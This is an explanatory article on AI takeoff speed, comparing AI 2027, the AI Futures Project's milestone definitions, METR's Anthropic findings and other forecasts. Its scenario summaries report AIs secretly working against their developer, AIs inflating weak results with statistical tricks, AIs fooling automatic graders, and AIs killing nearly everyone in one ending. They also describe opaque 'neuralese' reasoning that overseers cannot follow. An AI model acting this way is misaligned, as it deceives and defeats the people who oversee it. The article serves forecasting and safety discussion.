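# Stepwise scenarios from current AI to superintelligence and what they imply about takeoff speed

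## What do takeoff and a stepwise scenario mean?

In discussions of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), *takeoff* is the period between a specified early milestone, such as AI that does all of a developer's programming, and superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. Takeoff speed refers to how long that period lasts. Some forecasters expect months and others decades. Compared with a ten-year takeoff, a ten-month one would leave very little time to test systems, pass laws and correct mistakes.

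One way to estimate the length of takeoff is to divide the path to superintelligence into named steps and estimate how long each would take. The best-known attempt is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Eli Lifland, one of its main writers, says in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that AI in the scenario goes from automated coding to superintelligence in about a year.

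*Timelines*, unlike takeoff forecasts, give the date when a milestone arrives. Suppose two forecasters both expect fully automated coding at the start of 2029, but one expects superintelligence at the start of 2030 and the other at the start of 2040. They have the same timeline for coding, but the first expects a takeoff of one year and the second a takeoff of eleven. If automated coding arrived exactly on schedule, both would have been right about that date, and they would still disagree about takeoff speed.

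Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, debated the researcher Ege Erdil in November 2026. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Both dates are timelines rather than estimates of takeoff speed, and they are for slightly different end points. Without each man's date for a common starting milestone, nobody can tell how much of the thirteen-year gap comes from a difference in takeoff speed and how much from a later start.

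A forecast of takeoff itself doesn't need a calendar date. Lifland made such a forecast in December 2025, in the post introducing the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a simulation of AI progress. He estimated a 30% chance of superintelligence within one year of an automated coder (an AI that could replace a company's whole human coding staff) and a 60% chance within three years. The other 40% covers slower takeoffs and those that never reach superintelligence.

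The timing of the milestones and the speed of takeoff may still be related. In the simulation, runs with early milestones tend to have fast takeoffs, partly because the modellers linked the rate at which AI improves at coding to the rate at which it improves at choosing research directions. Kokotajlo was not sure that this pattern is right. He argued that if the milestones come late, developers will have accumulated vast computing power by then, and takeoff could be extremely fast.

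### From Good's explosion to Christiano's doublings

The underlying argument goes back to 1965, when the British statistician I. J. Good published "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He did not say how long it would take, and his argument does not settle the question, because each machine may be a better designer than the last but each further improvement may also be harder to find.

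In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, classified takeoffs by the time between roughly human-level general intelligence and radical superintelligence. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Lifland uses "fast takeoff" for anything under a year, which includes takeoffs lasting months that Bostrom would call moderate. Bostrom also expressed the gap in Good's argument as a ratio, in which the rate at which intelligence grows equals the "optimization power" applied to improving the system divided by its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. If the effort grows faster than the resistance, progress accelerates.

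In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson argued for gradual change against Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of a sudden takeoff. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, later took over the gradualist side of that debate. Christiano's 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds" used an economic test instead of elapsed time. Under this test, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, and fast if the one-year doubling comes without an earlier four-year doubling.

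Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be very fast by historical standards. World output now grows by roughly 3% a year, which doubles it in a little over 23 years. To double in four years, it would have to grow by about 19% a year, far faster than the world economy has ever sustained. In a slow takeoff, AI has enormous effects before growth reaches its fastest rate, because, Christiano argued, somewhat weaker systems would already be doing much of the work.

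A weakness of this test is that it measures output in prices. Astral Codex Ten remarks that the framing works only with some way to put a dollar value on whatever AIs might build for their own purposes after wiping out humanity. Even if humanity survives, a system could become superintelligent inside a data centre well before its work shows up in any national accounts.

A gradualist can still expect superintelligence soon. In a November 2026 interview, published as *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that, without any slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year.

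### One path, several speeds

These writers start and stop the clock in different places, so they can give the same course of events opposite labels. In an invented example, AI does all coding from January 2028 and all AI research from January 2029, superintelligence follows in July 2029, and world output doubles within a single year for the first time in 2034. Takeoff to superintelligence lasts six months if counted from automated research and eighteen if counted from automated coding. Someone who cares more about factories and power stations than about what happens on a server would count from automated coding to 2034 and get about six years. Christiano's test depends on whether output had already doubled over some four-year period before the one-year doubling, which the example doesn't specify.

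The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists the events that people may mean when they give a date for transformative AI. They include developing a system with a particular capability, AI taking over AI research, AI having effects in the physical world, and a "point of no return" after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. These events can be years apart. In the AI 2027 scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2027, robots and factories are built rapidly in 2028, and AIs are effectively running everything by 2030.

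Small changes in definition also matter. The AI Futures Project first used a demanding milestone, the superhuman coder, and later added the automated coder, which is easier to reach and so should come earlier. Measuring takeoff from the automated coder makes it longer, even if the forecaster's expectations haven't changed.

### What makes AI improve

The milestones result from a more or less continuous process with four main inputs. *Training compute* is the computing power used to produce a particular model. *Algorithms*, broadly defined to include data and training methods, determine how much capability the developer gets out of that computing power. To find better algorithms, a developer needs *research labour*, the people (and now AIs) who think of ideas and write the code, and *experiment compute*, the computing power used to test those ideas. Labour and experiment compute can only partly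 substitute for each other, since a thousand brilliant researchers sharing one chip would spend most of their time waiting for results.

*Effective compute* puts training compute and algorithms on one scale:

effective compute = training compute × software efficiency

Suppose a company trains its new model with three times the computing power of the old one, using improved methods that need half as much computing power to reach the same performance. Software efficiency has doubled, so effective compute has risen sixfold. This growth in software efficiency is called *software progress*. It matters to takeoff because new chips and power stations take a long time to build, whereas a company can use a better training method in its next run. In most of the AI Futures Project's simulations, software accounts for the larger share of progress towards very capable AI.

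*AI research uplift* is how many times faster software progress runs with AI help than with human researchers alone. AI 2027 called it the progress multiplier, and Lifland recalls that the scenario put it at 1.5 for early 2026. With an uplift of 1.5, a year of AI-assisted research yields as much software progress as eighteen months of unassisted work.

People easily confuse this with the productivity of individual workers and the pace of AI progress as a whole, including hardware, both of which are also called speed-up. The two can differ widely. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen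 since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), while staff who used the strongest internal model rated themselves around 12 times as productive. Anthropic had METR redact most of the evidence METR found most informative, which limits what outsiders can check.

Exaggeration probably explains part of the gap between 12 and 1.9. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd discusses an earlier survey of Anthropic staff that gave an average of 4 times, while the researcher Ryan Greenblatt put the true gain in labour productivity at about 1.6. Todd also cites a METR study in which software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI had helped them. But the two figures would differ even if people estimated accurately, because faster workers still have to wait for the same experiment compute.

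Overall progress and research uplift also differ because overall progress depends partly on larger training runs, which AI help does not speed up. METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic was due to AI. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, AI would make overall progress 1.7 times as fast. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the same figure. Suppose, for illustration, that at the old pace half of the growth in effective compute (counted in doublings) came from larger training runs and half from software. If AI sped up only the software half, an uplift of 2 would make overall progress 1.5 times as fast, and reaching 1.7 would take an uplift of 2.4. A figure like "1.7x" is therefore hard to interpret unless its author specifies whether it refers to overall progress or research uplift.

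The last measure, *time horizon*, describes what a model can do rather than how it was developed. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, gives the same tasks to an AI, and fits a curve of the AI's success rate against the human time. The AI's 50% time horizon is the human time for tasks it completes half the time; its 80% horizon is shorter. An AI with a four-hour horizon may finish or fail a task of that length in minutes, because the four hours refer to how long the task takes a person.

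Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on the jobs people there give to AI. The AI Futures Project had a different difficulty. Its model used time horizons to set the amount of effective compute an automated coder would need, which requires guessing what horizon such a coder would have. Kokotajlo wondered whether a horizon of one month at 80% reliability would be enough, or whether it would have to be a hundred years. An AI that beats humans at tasks of every length has, in a sense, an infinite horizon, so the trend should eventually bend upwards, but no one knows when. By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, had come to prefer extrapolating *coding uplift*, the speed-up that AI gives to software engineers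 at the leading companies.

### Scenarios, predictions and recommendations

A stepwise scenario is a dated sequence of capability steps in which each step helps to produce the next. This causal link distinguishes it from a list of forecasts. For example, an AI that automates coding speeds up a company's research, which leads to an AI that can choose its own experiments, and that AI speeds up the work on its successor. If one step comes a year late, all the later steps are delayed, and if a step speeds up research less than assumed, the gaps after it grow.

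A stepwise scenario has to pick one date for superintelligence, while a prediction about an uncertain future is a spread of probabilities. The scenario can therefore hardly be a prediction in the strict sense, though readers tend to take it for one. Its writer could pick the most likely year or the median, and these can differ. Suppose a forecaster gives superintelligence a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 15% in 2029, and spreads the remaining 50% thinly over later years or never. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is the end of 2029. Something like this happened with AI 2027. Lifland says that the date matched Kokotajlo's median when the writing began, that this median had moved somewhat later by publication, and that the team still regarded 2027 as one of the most likely years.

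A scenario that follows the most likely event at every step can leave out something that is more likely than not to happen. Lifland told AXRP that this is why the authors did not write theirs that way. Suppose a drastic event has a 3% chance of happening in any given month. The most likely outcome each month is that it doesn't happen, so a story built on that rule will never include it. Yet if the months are independent, the chance of getting through two years without it is 0.97 to the power of 24, or about 48%. The authors instead included as much detail as they could while keeping the whole story plausible, and accepted that many particulars were improbable. Lifland recalls giving the specific goals that the AIs develop in the story a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

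A scenario is also different from a recommendation, though the two endings of AI 2027 make them easy to confuse. In one ending, the leading company races ahead and the AIs eventually kill nearly everyone. In the other, it slows down for a few months and humans stay in control. This second ending is not a recommendation. Lifland describes it as an attempt to imagine success, and says that even there the people involved could not be confident that things would go well. The team tried to write a version in which success depended less on luck, but could not find one that seemed realistic.

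In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues wrote that an AI able to replace all human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". In the same post they called for such a slowdown, ideally an industry-wide pause and then an international agreement. The forecast and the recommendation are consistent, but if developers pause and the milestone does not arrive, the forecast will have been neither right nor wrong, because it assumed no slowdown.

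## Which milestones separate present AI from superintelligence?

The AI Futures Project has used six milestones. The superhuman coder (SC) and the automated coder (AC) concern programming. The superhuman AI researcher (SAR) and the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) concern AI research as a whole, and top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) and artificial superintelligence (ASI) concern all intellectual work. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to AI 2027, defined SC, SAR, SIAR and ASI. By December 2025 the AI Futures Project had added AC and TED-AI and had made SAR easier to reach, so SAR forecasts from early 2025 and from 2026 refer to slightly different systems.

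| Milestone | What the AI must be able to do | Computing power it may use |
|---|---|---|
| AC | As much coding as a developer's whole human coding staff would do without AI | 5% of the developer's |
| SC | Coding tasks in AI research at 30 times the speed of the developer's best coder, with 30 times as many agents as the developer has human researchers | 5% of the developer's |
| SAR (April 2025) | The same as SC, but for all of AI research | 5% of the developer's |
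| SAR (December 2025) | Everything an AC can do, plus choosing and interpreting experiments as well as a human staff whose members all equal the best one | 1% of the developer's, with 5% for the coding |
| SIAR | AI research, with a lead over the developer's best researcher twice as large as that researcher's lead over the median one | As for SAR |
| TED-AI | Virtually all cognitive tasks, at least as well as top human experts | Half of US AI computing power, for any tenth of US remote jobs |
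| ASI | Virtually all cognitive tasks, with a lead over the best human twice as large as that human's lead over the median professional | The resources of a large technology company |

To have an SC, a developer with 1,000 human researchers must be able to run 30,000 AI agents on 5% of its computing power, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast, on average, as its best coder. Together, the agents would do as much coding as 900,000 copies of that person. Speed is measured by the time an agent takes to finish a task, excluding any wait for experiments to run, so an agent that thinks only ten times as fast could still qualify if it wasted less effort. The agents must also cover the specialities of the developer's other top coders.

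Kokotajlo and Lifland chose 5% because they expected developers to be using about that share of their computing power for automated research by then. They take the number of human researchers from a projection made in 2025, not the actual payroll. Otherwise, a developer that sacked half its researchers would need only half as many agents, and would move closer to the milestone without improving its AI.

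The December version of SAR drops both factors of 30. It centres on *research taste*, the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. The computing allowance for research taste is smaller than for coding because developers currently put less human labour into choosing experiments than into writing code.

The AI Futures Project requires a TED-AI to be able to automate 95% of the jobs that Americans do remotely, if given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. It needn't do all these jobs at once, since there may not be enough chips, but it must be able to do any tenth of them using half the country's AI computing power.

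### Twice the gap between median and best

SIAR and ASI lie beyond any human level, so their definitions need a way to measure skill that no person has. Kokotajlo and Lifland use the spread in skill among people as the unit. Between November 2024 and March 2025 they asked eight friends, all current or former staff of OpenAI or Google DeepMind, how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person there instead of the median one. The median answer was 6.25 times. For research taste alone it was 3.25 times, and Kokotajlo and Lifland use the lower figure for the later milestones, where they expect engineering to matter less.

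If the median researcher's taste has a value of 1, the best researcher's is 3.25, so crossing the gap between them means multiplying by 3.25. Crossing twice that gap means multiplying by 3.25 twice, or by about 10.6. A SIAR therefore has roughly 10.6 times the taste of the best researcher and 34 times that of the median one. Kokotajlo and Lifland round the 10.6 to ten and multiply it by their estimate that a SAR would speed up software progress 25 times, which gives 250 times for a SIAR.

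Measuring the gap by subtraction instead of as a ratio would have defined a far weaker machine. The best researcher's score of 3.25 is 2.25 above 1, and adding twice that gap to 3.25 gives 7.75, only 2.4 times the best. Kokotajlo and Lifland prefer ratios because they think ratios better fit the real spread of researchers, in which a few people are far ahead of the rest.

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project restated the rule in standard deviations, the usual measure of spread around an average. If the best researcher is three standard deviations above the median, a SIAR is nine above it. On a bell curve, about one person in 740 reaches the first level and about one in nine billion billion reaches the second. The group asks readers to imagine drawing extra researchers from parallel Earths, which is a fair way to explain the arithmetic but also shows how far it goes beyond anything anyone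 has observed.

The threshold is sensitive to the survey figure. Lifland and colleagues reported that by August 2026 Lifland had raised his estimate of the gap in taste to 4 times, while his co-author Brendan Halstead favoured 4.35. Squaring these gives thresholds of 16 and 19 instead of 10.6. A forecaster who raises her estimate of how much people differ in taste therefore also raises the threshold for SIAR, even if she has learned nothing new about AI.

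The definition of ASI follows the same rule, but with a whole profession in place of one company's staff. In a small and very selective profession, the median member may be close to the best, so even twice the gap between them would be small. The December version therefore replaces the actual median professional with a hypothetical one, the median person if everyone who had taken the SAT (the American college admission test) had trained for the job.

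### Hard cases

An AI that writes all of a developer's code but can't judge which experiment to run next can be an AC or even an SC, but not a SAR, because the first two definitions leave out the choice of experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland treat a milder version of this as the normal case, with elite human scientists directing large teams of coding agents. They projected that the first SC would have research taste at about the 25th percentile of a leading company's researchers, while Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, the companion supplement on dates, expected at least the 50th. Neither figure is part of the SC definition, but the better the first SC's taste, the less it still has to learn before it becomes a SAR.

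A developer could also have an AI as good as its best scientist without reaching any of the research milestones, if each agent needed too many chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland projected that the leading developer would have the equivalent of ten million H100s (an Nvidia AI chip) in 2027. They calculated that 5% of these, or 500,000 chips, could run 50,000 agents at 30 times human speed, which is ten chips per agent. If an AI equaled the best human researcher but needed 1,000 chips per agent, the same 500,000 chips would run only 500 agents, a hundredth of the number needed, and the AI would fail the April 2025 test for SAR. Under the December version, it would have 1% of the developer's chips, enough for 100 agents, and these would have to match the judgment of an entire research staff.

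Lifland and Jurkovic treat this problem as a separate step for coders. Lifland's median estimate was about seven months of progress, at the 2024 rate, to get from an AI that codes at human cost and speed to one that meets SC's factors of 30. His 80% interval ran from one month to four years.

An AI that excels at AI research but is hopeless at tax law or at reading an architect's drawings could be a SIAR, though not TED-AI or ASI. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought that most of the research skill would carry over to other fields, and guessed that extending it to all cognitive tasks would take about half as large a jump as the one from SAR to SIAR. This is among the least certain parts of their work, and the December post calls the newer model's translation from research ability to general ability "very rough". An AI could also pass the TED-AI test while failing at one remote job in twenty, and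 the test excludes physical work such as repairing a pipe or nursing a patient.

Finally, the first SC might already be a SAR. Coding is part of AI research, so SC can't come after SAR, but the step from SC to SAR takes no time if coding is the last skill the AI lacks. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave this a 15% chance. They cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find easy are often hard for machines and vice versa, which makes it difficult to guess what machines will learn last. They also suggest that research skill may come with advanced coding skill, or that a great engineer and a great scientist differ mainly in what they know. They gave a 55% chance that the AI would still be held back by a lack of suitable training tasks, and a 30% chance that it would be held back by an unsolved scientific problem.

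### From superhuman coder to automated coder

On AXRP, Lifland explained the difference between SC and AC as a choice between workforces. If a developer would be equally happy with the AI or with its ordinary human coders, the AI is an AC. If the developer would accept the AI in exchange for 30 copies of every coder, all sped up 30 times, the AI is an SC. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, at first thought AC was the harder target because he took the factors of 30 as help the AI needed to equal a normal staff, rather than as multipliers on the staff it has to equal.

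Lifland mentioned "various reasons" for moving to AC but didn't list them. The December post notes only that AC has a weaker efficiency requirement. One likely reason is that AC separates two questions that SC combines, whether AI can do the whole job and whether it can do it at enormous speed and scale. A developer that could replace its entire coding staff with AI would already work very differently, even if the AI were only as fast as the staff.

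AC is still a demanding milestone, because the AI has to handle even the coding tasks that suit it least. By the time it can, it will probably be far better than people at most other coding tasks. In August 2026, Kokotajlo estimated that human coders were working twice as fast with AI as without it, and that they would be working about 20 times as fast by the time AC arrived. The group's full model gave 32 times for the latter figure.

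Counting from AC instead of SC can add many months to the measured takeoff. If a forecaster expects AC in January 2029, SC in September 2029 and ASI in September 2030, her takeoff lasts twelve months from SC and twenty from AC. With Lifland's settings, the December 2025 version of the AI Futures Project's model gave a 38% chance of going from SC to ASI at least as fast as AI 2027's median of about a year, but only a 26% chance of going from AC to ASI in under a year.

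Comparing AI 2027's one-year takeoff with a later figure counted from AC therefore overstates how much the group slowed its forecast. The forecast did slow somewhat, since the median time from SC to ASI also lengthened.

For SAR, the looser definition affects the date. In AI 2027, a SAR that meets both factors of 30 arrives in August 2027. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues again forecast SAR for 2027, but they meant the easier milestone, so the two forecasts agree less than they appear to.

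### Definitions by preference

During 2026 the group began to describe its milestones by what a company would prefer. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines AC as the point at which a developer would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Similarly, in the November post, a developer with a SAR would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human researchers and no AI.

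No company is likely to face either choice, but the wording combines speed, quality, cost and numbers in one judgment that a manager could understand. It's easy to read too much into that judgment, though, because a company that would rather lose its people than its AI may still need its people badly.

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster, makes finer distinctions in a post for the blog Planned Obsolescence. In her terms, AI reaches *adequacy* in a field when it can make any progress there without people. It reaches *parity* when losing the AI would slow the field more than losing the people would, and *supremacy* when removing the people would speed up progress. She notes that computers have passed supremacy in chess, where a human partner hinders them.

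Suppose a developer makes 100 units of progress a month with people and AI together, 20 with people alone and 30 with AI alone. It would rather lose its people than its AI, so it has passed Cotra's parity and the AI Futures Project's preference test. But it doesn't meet Cotra's earlier definition of full automation of AI research, because losing all its people would reduce its progress by 70%, and that definition requires a reduction of less than 25%. Cotra warns that when forecasters expect powerful AI within a few years, the choice of definition can double or triple their median forecast.

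The short preference wording also leaves out the conditions that made AC precise. A developer that devoted 40% of its chips to coding agents might prefer them to its engineers long before the agents could do the same work on 5%. Engineers who had relied on AI for years would also struggle if they suddenly lost it, so the company would prefer to keep the AI partly to avoid the disruption. On the AXRP podcast, Lifland said to ignore this effect and imagine people who have no trouble adjusting to work without AI.

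### What an outsider can observe

A direct test would require some of a developer's staff to work without AI, and few people want to. Filan told Lifland that for this reason METR could no longer really measure how much AI speeds people up. One METR study found that AI made participants only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues noted in August that METR thought these figures were too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. This selection problem should get worse as AI improves, which is when the measurement would be most useful.

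Cotra expects adequacy to be especially hard to detect, because when AI first becomes barely able to carry on research alone, nobody will have a reason to test this by handing the research over. She thought the field might already have passed this point unnoticed.

Outsiders also see new models late. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that a developer's internal models would be about five weeks ahead of its public ones, with an 80% interval from roughly one week to six months. According to The Indian Express, the models behind the recent acceleration at Anthropic were still unreleased when METR reported on them in November 2026, and one of them had finished training in July, more than three months earlier.

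Access to the company helps a good deal. METR spent eleven weeks investigating, with internal data and staff interviews, and found human researchers still in control. According to Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder whose response appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), one of METR's conclusions was that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. If that is right, Anthropic didn't have a SAR, but it could still have had an AC, which needs no skill at directing research.

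The public cannot verify much of this because Anthropic redacted some of the evidence. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. Even full publication might not have settled the matter. METR writes that much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remained unsure what to make of it.

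In November, Lifland and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by inferring AI's research taste from its effect on overall progress. They kept only the runs of their model in which AI sped up overall progress as much as METR's figures implied. In the median of these runs, AI's research taste in September 2026 already equalled a median researcher's. This result depends on METR's estimates of the acceleration and of AI's share in it, and on a model whose estimated probability of such a speed-up was below 4% three months earlier. It doesn't come from a direct comparison of Anthropic's models with its researchers.

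## How do published scenarios order and date the steps?

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) predicts a superhuman coder (SC) in March 2027, a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in August, a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) in November and artificial superintelligence (ASI) in December. Other writers start from similar AI systems but predict a takeoff lasting ten years, or no takeoff at all. They disagree mostly about what happens after AI has learned to code.

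### The storyline of AI 2027

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company three to nine months ahead of its rivals. In late 2025 OpenBrain is building the largest data centres in the world. It trains its next model, Agent-1, mainly to help with AI research, because automating more of that research should widen its lead. By early 2026 Agent-1 gives an uplift of 1.5. It solves well-specified coding problems very quickly but fails at simple tasks that take a long time. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare it to "a scatterbrained employee who thrives under careful management".

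With Agent-1's help, OpenBrain trains Agent-2 on large amounts of artificial data. It also spends about $4 billion a year paying people to record themselves doing long tasks, which Agent-1 does poorly. By January 2027, Agent-2 gives an uplift of 3. It designs and runs experiments almost as well as the top human experts, but its research taste only matches that of a 25th-percentile OpenBrain scientist. Every human researcher now manages a team of AIs.

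Thousands of copies of Agent-2 work on new methods, and two of these make Agent-3 possible. The first, *neuralese*, changes how a model reasons. Current language models reason at length by writing text, and each token (a word or piece of a word) holds about 17 bits of information. With neuralese, a model would feed its internal state, a list of thousands of numbers, back into itself, and could pass more than 1,000 times as much information from one step to the next. In the second, *iterated distillation and amplification*, OpenBrain uses a lot of compute to get better answers out of a model, for instance by letting it think longer or by running many copies and keeping the best result. It then trains a new model to reach the same answers with less compute, and repeats the process with the new model.

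Agent-3, the superhuman coder, arrives in March 2027. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders at 30 times human speed, but the uplift rises only from 3 to 4, because research has other bottlenecks and each extra coder adds less than the one before. OpenBrain benefits more from being able to quickly build training exercises for the skills Agent-3 lacks. In one exercise, a thousand copies receive a few hundred chips and some research problems, and are scored on how impressive their results are.

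By June the uplift is 10, so OpenBrain makes nearly a year's algorithmic progress every month. OpenBrain hasn't fully automated research by Cotra's test, because research would slow by half without the human staff and the test allows a loss of less than 25%. In August the uplift reaches 25 and OpenBrain has its SAR. In September Agent-4 appears, running as 300,000 copies at about 50 times human speed. Together the copies have the thinking time of 15 million researchers, but the uplift is only about 50 because OpenBrain doesn't have enough chips for all the experiments they could run.

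In AI 2027, Agent-4 works out how its own neural network functions in November 2027 and turns much of it into efficient, readable code. The result is Agent-5, the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR). Although its training has concentrated on AI research, it learns other fields so fast that OpenBrain has artificial superintelligence (ASI) by December.

OpenBrain would make about 20 years of algorithmic progress in the nine months from March to the end of November if the uplift were 4 from March to May, 10 in June and July, 25 in August, 50 in September, and 70 in October and November. (The story gives 70 for October, and using it again for November is a cautious guess.) This assumes that there are 20 years of progress left to make. As Kokotajlo and colleagues explain, faster research also reaches its limits sooner. If human researchers would run out of improvements in five to ten years,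 AIs working 100 times as fast would run out in about three to five weeks.

### What the story leaves unexplained

Kokotajlo and Lifland calculated the intervals between steps without relying on any of the inventions in the story. They estimated how long human researchers would need for each step and adjusted for the speed-up from AI. If neuralese never works, the forecast hardly changes, because some other method might do the same job. For the same reason, a convincing account of neuralese is no evidence that the superhuman coder (SC) will arrive in March 2027.

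Kokotajlo and colleagues explain each advance in less detail as the AIs become more capable. Neuralese and iterated distillation both come from published research, and they explain why companies hadn't yet adopted neuralese in their leading models: it stops a model from processing many words at once during training, which makes training less efficient. They say much less about research taste. In their scenario, it is hard to train in March 2027 because feedback is slow and data are scarce, but five months later OpenBrain's AI matches the best human researcher at it.

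The exercises that reward impressive results are supposed to close this gap. But they would also encourage Agent-3 to use statistical tricks to make weak results look exciting, as it does elsewhere in the story. To score the exercises properly, OpenBrain would need a judge who already had good research taste.

In AI 2027, Agent-4 learns far more efficiently than Agent-3 because Agent-3 knows a great deal about brains and algorithms and has thousands of copies doing research. The scenario doesn't explain how Agent-4 comes to understand its own network. This gap is forgivable, since nobody can describe an invention before someone has made it, but it means that the dates from August onwards depend on the arithmetic alone.

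Kokotajlo and colleagues also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out the development of advanced AI. The AI Futures Project starts this exercise in April 2027, when an American company has just built an SC. The players' decisions may show how companies and governments would respond to a takeoff, but they can't show whether the first step will happen.

Kokotajlo and colleagues thought the progress they describe for 2027 could plausibly go about five times faster or slower, so a year could become ten weeks or five years. They also expected a later superhuman coder (SC) to mean a longer takeoff, since a hard first step suggests the others will be hard too. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the scenario as a story, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario. He and other members of the team expected slower automation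 and put the intelligence explosion later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s.

### The slowdown ending

The two endings share events up to October 2027. By then OpenBrain's safety team has found signs that Agent-4 is secretly working against the company, and a committee of executives and officials must decide whether to keep using it. DeepCent, a Chinese rival working from a stolen copy of Agent-2, is two months behind. The committee votes six to four to continue in the racing ending, and by the same margin to slow down and reassess in the slowdown ending.

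OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down, goes back to older models and builds Safer-1, which has to reason in English so that people can follow its thinking. This makes it less capable, with an uplift of 20 compared with Agent-4's 70, but OpenBrain still makes 20 months' algorithmic progress in a month. The president shuts down the AI projects of the five trailing American companies and has most of their chips sold to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%. In January 2028 Safer-2 matches Agent-4 as it was in October. Safer-3 reaches an uplift of 200 in February, and Safer-4 is superintelligent in April.

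The slowdown therefore delays superintelligence by only four months, lengthening the takeoff from nine months to thirteen. OpenBrain can hold back only as long as it has a lead, and the lead is gone by December. A later variant, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), puts two American competitors just one month behind OpenBrain going into 2027, which would leave a company acting alone almost no room to slow down.

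### A single leap to automated research

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described a similar scenario with fewer steps in "Situational Awareness", a series of essays from June 2024. He started from the progress made in the four years between the language models GPT-2 and GPT-4. He estimated that training compute and algorithmic efficiency had each been growing roughly threefold a year. Developers had also made models more useful through what he called "unhobbling", such as giving them tools. Aschenbrenner thought that another jump of the same size could plausibly produce an AI able to do the work of an AI researcher by 2027.

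His scenario has no separate milestone for coding. Once AI can do a researcher's whole job, companies run millions of copies, which he argued could compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. At half an order of magnitude a year, a decade of progress makes algorithms 100,000 times more efficient. He expected superintelligence by the end of the 2020s.

Aschenbrenner's forecast of ten years' progress in one year requires an average uplift of 10. In AI 2027, OpenBrain reaches that uplift in June 2027 and 50 by September, so AI 2027 forecasts a higher peak research speed. It is more cautious about the early stages, when AI writes all the code but the uplift is only 4, whereas Aschenbrenner goes straight from AI that helps researchers to AI that replaces them. He considers the objection that millions of AI researchers would have to share a limited number of chips, and replies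 that they would waste fewer experiments on bugs and bad ideas. That reply assumes that the first automated researchers have good research taste, which in AI 2027 is the skill AI takes longest to acquire.

### Scenarios in which the chain breaks

*The future of AI*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), contains five scenarios with two endings each, ranging from an AI winter to an intelligence explosion. The scenarios differ in whether automated research leads to rapid growth in capabilities or progress levels off, and in whether one developer dominates or several compete.

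To construct its scenarios, CFG listed 25 factors that could change major decisions about AI policy, investment or research, then kept nine that were as independent of one another as possible. It treated each of the nine as either true or false, which gives 512 combinations. It then discarded the combinations it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest. One of the nine factors, automated AI research, counts as true if AI can speed up the whole research process at least threefold, even if nobody uses it that way.

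This method is poorly suited to describing takeoff speed, because a true-or-false factor can't distinguish a developer whose uplift stays at 3 from one whose uplift rises to 50. CFG defined a "discontinuous take-off", in which a developer goes from half-automated research to superintelligence in less than a month, but left it out of its nine factors. CFG's reason was that such a take-off mattered mainly because it made misalignment (AI with goals its developers didn't intend) more likely.

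The slower scenarios are still useful because they give reasons why one step might not lead to the next. In *Plateau*, developers run short of good training data and turn to automatic checkers that grade an AI's work. But each field needs its own checker, AIs learn to fool the checkers, and investors lose interest. At the start of 2027, the leading company makes a last attempt, with a new training method and five times as much computing power as any public model has used. In one ending the new AI is only slightly better and an AI winter follows, while in the other it is far more reliable. CFG doesn't explain why the same training run, which decides how the scenario ends, should turn out so differently.

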